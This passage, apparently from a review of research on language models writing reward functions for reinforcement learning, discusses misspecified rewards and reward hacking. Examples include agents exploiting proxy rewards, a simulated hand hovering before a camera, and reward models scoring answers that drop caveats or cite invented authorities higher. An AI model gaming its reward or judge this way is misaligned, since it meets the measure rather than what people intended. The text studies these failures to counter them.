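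In one series of revisions, Haiku's first draft gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. Haiku then removed the reward for holding the key and tried several exploration bonuses. The final version dropped those bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still too long, and the fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time.

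### How much the diagnosis contributed

The table makes the automatic diagnosis look more useful than it was, because the revision prompts, unlike the first-draft prompt, also contained a fixed list of common mistakes, including a warning against per-step bonuses. When Wang and colleagues kept the list and the trial results but removed the specific warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. With only the trial results and a request to improve the code, success was 68.6% and 11.5%.

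General advice about what tends to go wrong therefore accounted for much of the gain. The specific warnings may have added something, but the remaining differences of 10 and 16 points could be due to chance.

The warning about reward hacking was also unreliable. It appeared when the average reward in the trial was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, which can happen when an agent is learning normally. If the key and the door are each worth 0.5, an agent that has mastered both but not yet found the goal earns 1 per attempt and triggers the warning. In a small rerun with three seeds, removing the warning raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

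The detector did worse on tasks with simulated running robots. These tasks have no success test, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside a reward of about 2,000. It therefore warned of reward hacking every time, and Haiku removed useful parts of the reward. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return was 525 with this method and 882 when the researchers kept the simulator's own reward and used the trial episodes for longer training.

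A stricter comparison used the same advice and the same full interface description for the first draft as for the revisions. It covered three language models, with ten pairs of runs for each model and task.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first draft | DoorKey-8×8, revised | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
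| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There were too few runs, and the results varied too much, to conclude that revision is useless, but the finding does mean that the large gains in the first table depended partly on a weak initial prompt. A simple search using the same number of model calls and training episodes did about as well as the diagnosis. In this search, Haiku wrote two candidate rewards, kept the better one and revised it twice without any warnings, reaching 98.4% success on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor.

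In all these experiments, the goal was clear and the simulator could check whether it was met. The experiments therefore measure how well a language model can write shaping rewards for a known task, which is easier than working out what somebody wants.

### Detailed descriptions and imagined outcomes

Describing goals better is a natural remedy for misunderstanding them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on three of the tasks that Pan and colleagues used: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling cars on a highway. Each task had two alternative true rewards. For insulin, one put the patient's health first and the other put more weight on the cost of treatment.

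Gemini 3 wrote reward code with no description of the goal, with a description that a careful person might write, and with a very detailed one. Another language model had written the detailed description after reading the code of the true reward. The researchers compared how the generated and true rewards ranked 500 recorded attempts, using the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

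For the insulin task with health as the priority, the coefficient was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the very detailed one. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the differences are no larger than chance would explain. The detailed description also failed to produce a well-aligned reward for the first of the two goals in the other tasks. The detailed description worked well for simpler goals. When the true reward for traffic was the average speed of all vehicles, the coefficient rose from 0.67 without a description to 1.00 with the detailed one.

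The insulin reward shows how much a detailed description can leave out. Leaving aside death, the true cost at each step is

10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]² + 10 × insulin dose

where b is the blood glucose level in milligrams per decilitre. The glucose part is zero at about 139. It is about 25 at a level of 70 but only 8 at 208, although both are 69 units away from 139. The detailed description mentioned a non-linear penalty for leaving the target range, but not the range or the shape of the curve.

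It also asked for a very large penalty if the patient dies. An attempt lasts up to 5,760 steps, so a reward of −2 per step can total −11,520. If the penalty for death were 10,000, dying early could score better than surviving. The true reward uses a penalty of 10 trillion. A language model can easily choose a number that looks sensible but is wrong once the rewards are added up, as the experts did in the food-and-water grid world.

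Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), collects comparisons instead of numbers. In its first stage, one instance of Gemini plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about, drop whatever they can't measure with the available data, and write a Python function for each remaining feature. For the pandemic, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules.

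The second stage finds a weight for each feature. EARS makes up pairs of outcomes by drawing feature values at random, without running the simulator, and asks which outcome is better. Suppose one outcome has 1% of people critically ill under level-4 restrictions, and the other has 2% critically ill with no restrictions. Choosing the first implies that

cost of one percentage point of critical illness > 4 × cost of one restriction level

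The next question might compare 1% at level 4 with 1.5% at level 0, which tests whether one percentage point outweighs eight levels. EARS chooses the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights that still fit the answers. The options in each pair differ in at most two features to make the choice easier.

In one set of experiments, Gemini answered these questions itself, using the same written descriptions. For insulin with health as the priority, the coefficient was 0.84 with the very detailed description, compared with 0.21 when Gemini wrote the reward directly. This suggests that the description contained useful information that Gemini could apply to concrete cases but not turn into a good formula. The method made little difference for the traffic goal that combined speed with safe distances, where the coefficient was 0.20 with EARS and 0.17 with direct writing.

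In other experiments, the answers came from the true reward. These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers had to translate the true reward into Gemini's features and fitted the translation to the same 500 attempts they used for the final score. Still, they show that the choice of features matters. When EARS used the simulator's raw variables instead of Gemini's features, the coefficient for the insulin task fell from 0.74 to 0.44 with the health goal and from 0.71 to 0.07 with the cost goal.

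No human has answered EARS's questions yet. Some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, and a high coefficient does not rule out loopholes.

### When a reward is ready to use

Even a search with a good success test can reject a useful reward if it runs the test too early. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet. Suppose one candidate reward gives credit for moving towards the handle and another only for opening the door. An arm that never touches the handle learns nothing from the second reward, so the first looks better. Once the arm can grasp the handle, the second may look better.

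RHyVE therefore compares rewards at several points during training. At each point it copies the agent, including its value network and the state of the training algorithm, and trains one copy briefly on each candidate reward. It scores the copies with the same measure of success. If one reward wins consistently, RHyVE uses it throughout. If another reward overtakes an early winner and stays ahead, RHyVE switches to the new leader. When the comparisons are unclear, it does not switch.

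On the cabinet task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward meant to get learning started, while later comparisons favoured a reward closer to the task. Training briefly on the dense reward before switching to the closer one, rather than using the closer one from the start, raised the peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389 and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163. Doubling the length of this warm-up lowered the scores to 0.233 and 0.089.

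The comparisons take extra training. When the agent without a warm-up received the same amount of additional training, its peak score rose to 0.339, but its final score was 0.019. The warm-up therefore mainly helped the agent keep more of what it had learned, although the agent with the warm-up still lost more than half of its peak score by the end.

Two sets of rewards written by language models gave less consistent results. The same warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set and from 0.145 to 0.207 with the other. For the second set, the paper gives two different scores, 0.298 and 0.125, for the schedule the researchers chose in advance, and the lower one is worse than training without a warm-up. Every method reached the maximum on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task.

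Wu and colleagues conclude that one should treat a generated reward as a hypothesis and test it at the agent's current skill level. This advice also matters for methods such as Eureka, which trains a new policy from scratch on each candidate reward. The test still relies on a separate measure of success, so it can identify which reward currently works best for training, but not whether that measure is right.

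### Models that score the result themselves

A designer who can't write such a measure may let a model judge the agent's behaviour directly. The model's own preferences then become the proxy. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight open reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was good and the other was similar in length and style but had a particular flaw, such as citing an invented authority, skipping a step in the reasoning or answering a slightly different question. About two thirds of the pairs concerned law, policy and compliance.

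On the test portion, the reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They did much worse on particular flaws. For example, one model preferred the good answer only 21.4% of the time when the bad one had lost necessary caveats. Larger models were not reliably better. One with 20 billion parameters averaged 79.9%, below two with 3 billion and 8 billion.

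In training, a reward model's accuracy on its worst category matters more than its average accuracy. A policy that receives higher scores for leaving out caveats can learn to leave them out everywhere, even if the reward model judges most other qualities correctly. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not ensure that a reward model stays informative as the policy changes. Language models prompted to act as judges also have biases, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for a model's own writing.

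Liu and colleagues also propose a way to repair the reward model without retraining it. A reward model of this kind turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes its score as w · h, where w is a list of weights. Their method finds pairs of answers where the model scores the bad one higher, and averages the differences in h between the two. This average gives a direction in h associated with wrongly high scores, and the method reduces the weight on that direction.

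In a simplified case, h contains only accuracy and confident tone, with weights of 1 and 0.8. A good answer with values of 1 and 0 scores 1.0, while a less accurate but confident one with values of 0.5 and 1 scores 1.3. Removing the weight on tone lowers the second score to 0.5. The edits in the paper all went further than removal and made the weight negative. At a strength of 1.25, the weight on tone becomes −0.2 and the confident answer scores 0.3.

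The edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues' table shows small declines on the other flaws for three of the eight models, although they write that all eight improved. They did not train a language model with the edited rewards. A reversed weight could create a new loophole, for example by rewarding answers that hedge every statement.

### Why mistakes about the goal persist

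Pan and colleagues sorted misspecified rewards into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) calls misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In a misweighting error, the reward gives the right considerations the wrong weights. In an ontological error, it measures a different quantity instead of the intended one, and in a scope error, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A reward written by a language model can still contain any of these errors.

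Misspecification persists partly because the fitness function guiding a search is itself a proxy. Cardenoso and Caarls observe that this function can also be hard to define. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), about a racing game, reports the same difficulty, because success may be too vague or too complicated to express as a number.

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that a fitness function only has to recognise success, so it can be sparse. For the key robot, it could check once, at the end, that the person has the key and that nothing in the kitchen is broken. The language model then writes the shaping rewards, which the bicycle's designers and many of the experts in the grid-world study got wrong. This could remove a lot of misspecification in tasks where people can write a good final test.

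Having a language model write the reward helps less when the way an agent does the task matters. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), searches guided only by success rates can produce policies that reach the goal but ignore the instruction. The survey describes an alternative for a racing agent, in which one model describes pairs of video clips, another picks the better driver, and a person comments on the winner. This avoids writing a formula for good driving, but the search then depends on the models' judgement and on what the descriptions mention.

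Descriptions also leave things out. Stronger models can fill some gaps from general knowledge, and they write better code. On KeyCorridor, first drafts by Opus 5 led to 84.2% success, compared with 52.1% for Haiku with the same prompt. But general knowledge can't settle questions on which reasonable people differ. The two insulin goals apply to the same patient and the same simulator, and a request to "administer insulin" doesn't specify which one the user wants. A capable model could notice the ambiguity and ask. EARS includes such questions in its procedure, although so far a language model or a formula has answered them.

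A reward written in code can depend only on what the environment exposes. If the key robot's sensors do not record whether a vase has fallen, a reward function that reads those sensors cannot penalise breaking it. EARS drops objectives that it can't measure, so the reward may omit something important that a person named. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out, a reward computed by code is grounded only as far as the code represents the intended criterion.

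Designers can respond by changing what the agent and the reward function observe. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a method that searches over this whole interface instead of treating the observations as fixed. A model that takes video as input can also detect things the simulator doesn't report. But more information does not always produce better code. When Wang and colleagues stopped Haiku's code from using written descriptions of events, such as "opened door", average success over five runs on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. The generated code suggested that the descriptions had led Haiku to write overly specific rules.

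The more candidate rewards a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the fitness function. Suppose 1% of candidates train a policy that gets a perfect fitness score without doing the task. The chance of finding at least one such candidate is about 4% among four candidates and 98% among 400. The search will select it over any reward that teaches the task but scores lower, and later rounds will build on it.

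People who tune rewards by hand face the same risk, though they try fewer candidates. A designer can reduce the risk by judging the final policies with a measure that the search never used. Repeating the test with new random seeds, as Wu and colleagues did, protects against lucky results but not against a wrong measure, because the same exploit works with every seed.

Human feedback can correct mistakes that no written test anticipated, and it can be used to repair an existing reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that trains a policy on the existing proxy and asks people whether they prefer that policy's attempts or those of a trusted reference policy. It then changes the reward only for steps that the proxy had scored too highly. In the boat race, for example, it would lower the reward for hitting targets in the lagoon. On the tasks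 from Pan and colleagues, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from scratch using preferences.

The method can find a loophole only after a policy has started to use it, and it needs a reference policy that behaves acceptably. It also takes people's time, which *R²E* (2026) criticises in an earlier search guided by human ratings. People can judge only what they see, which is why the simulated hand could earn its reward by hovering in front of the camera.
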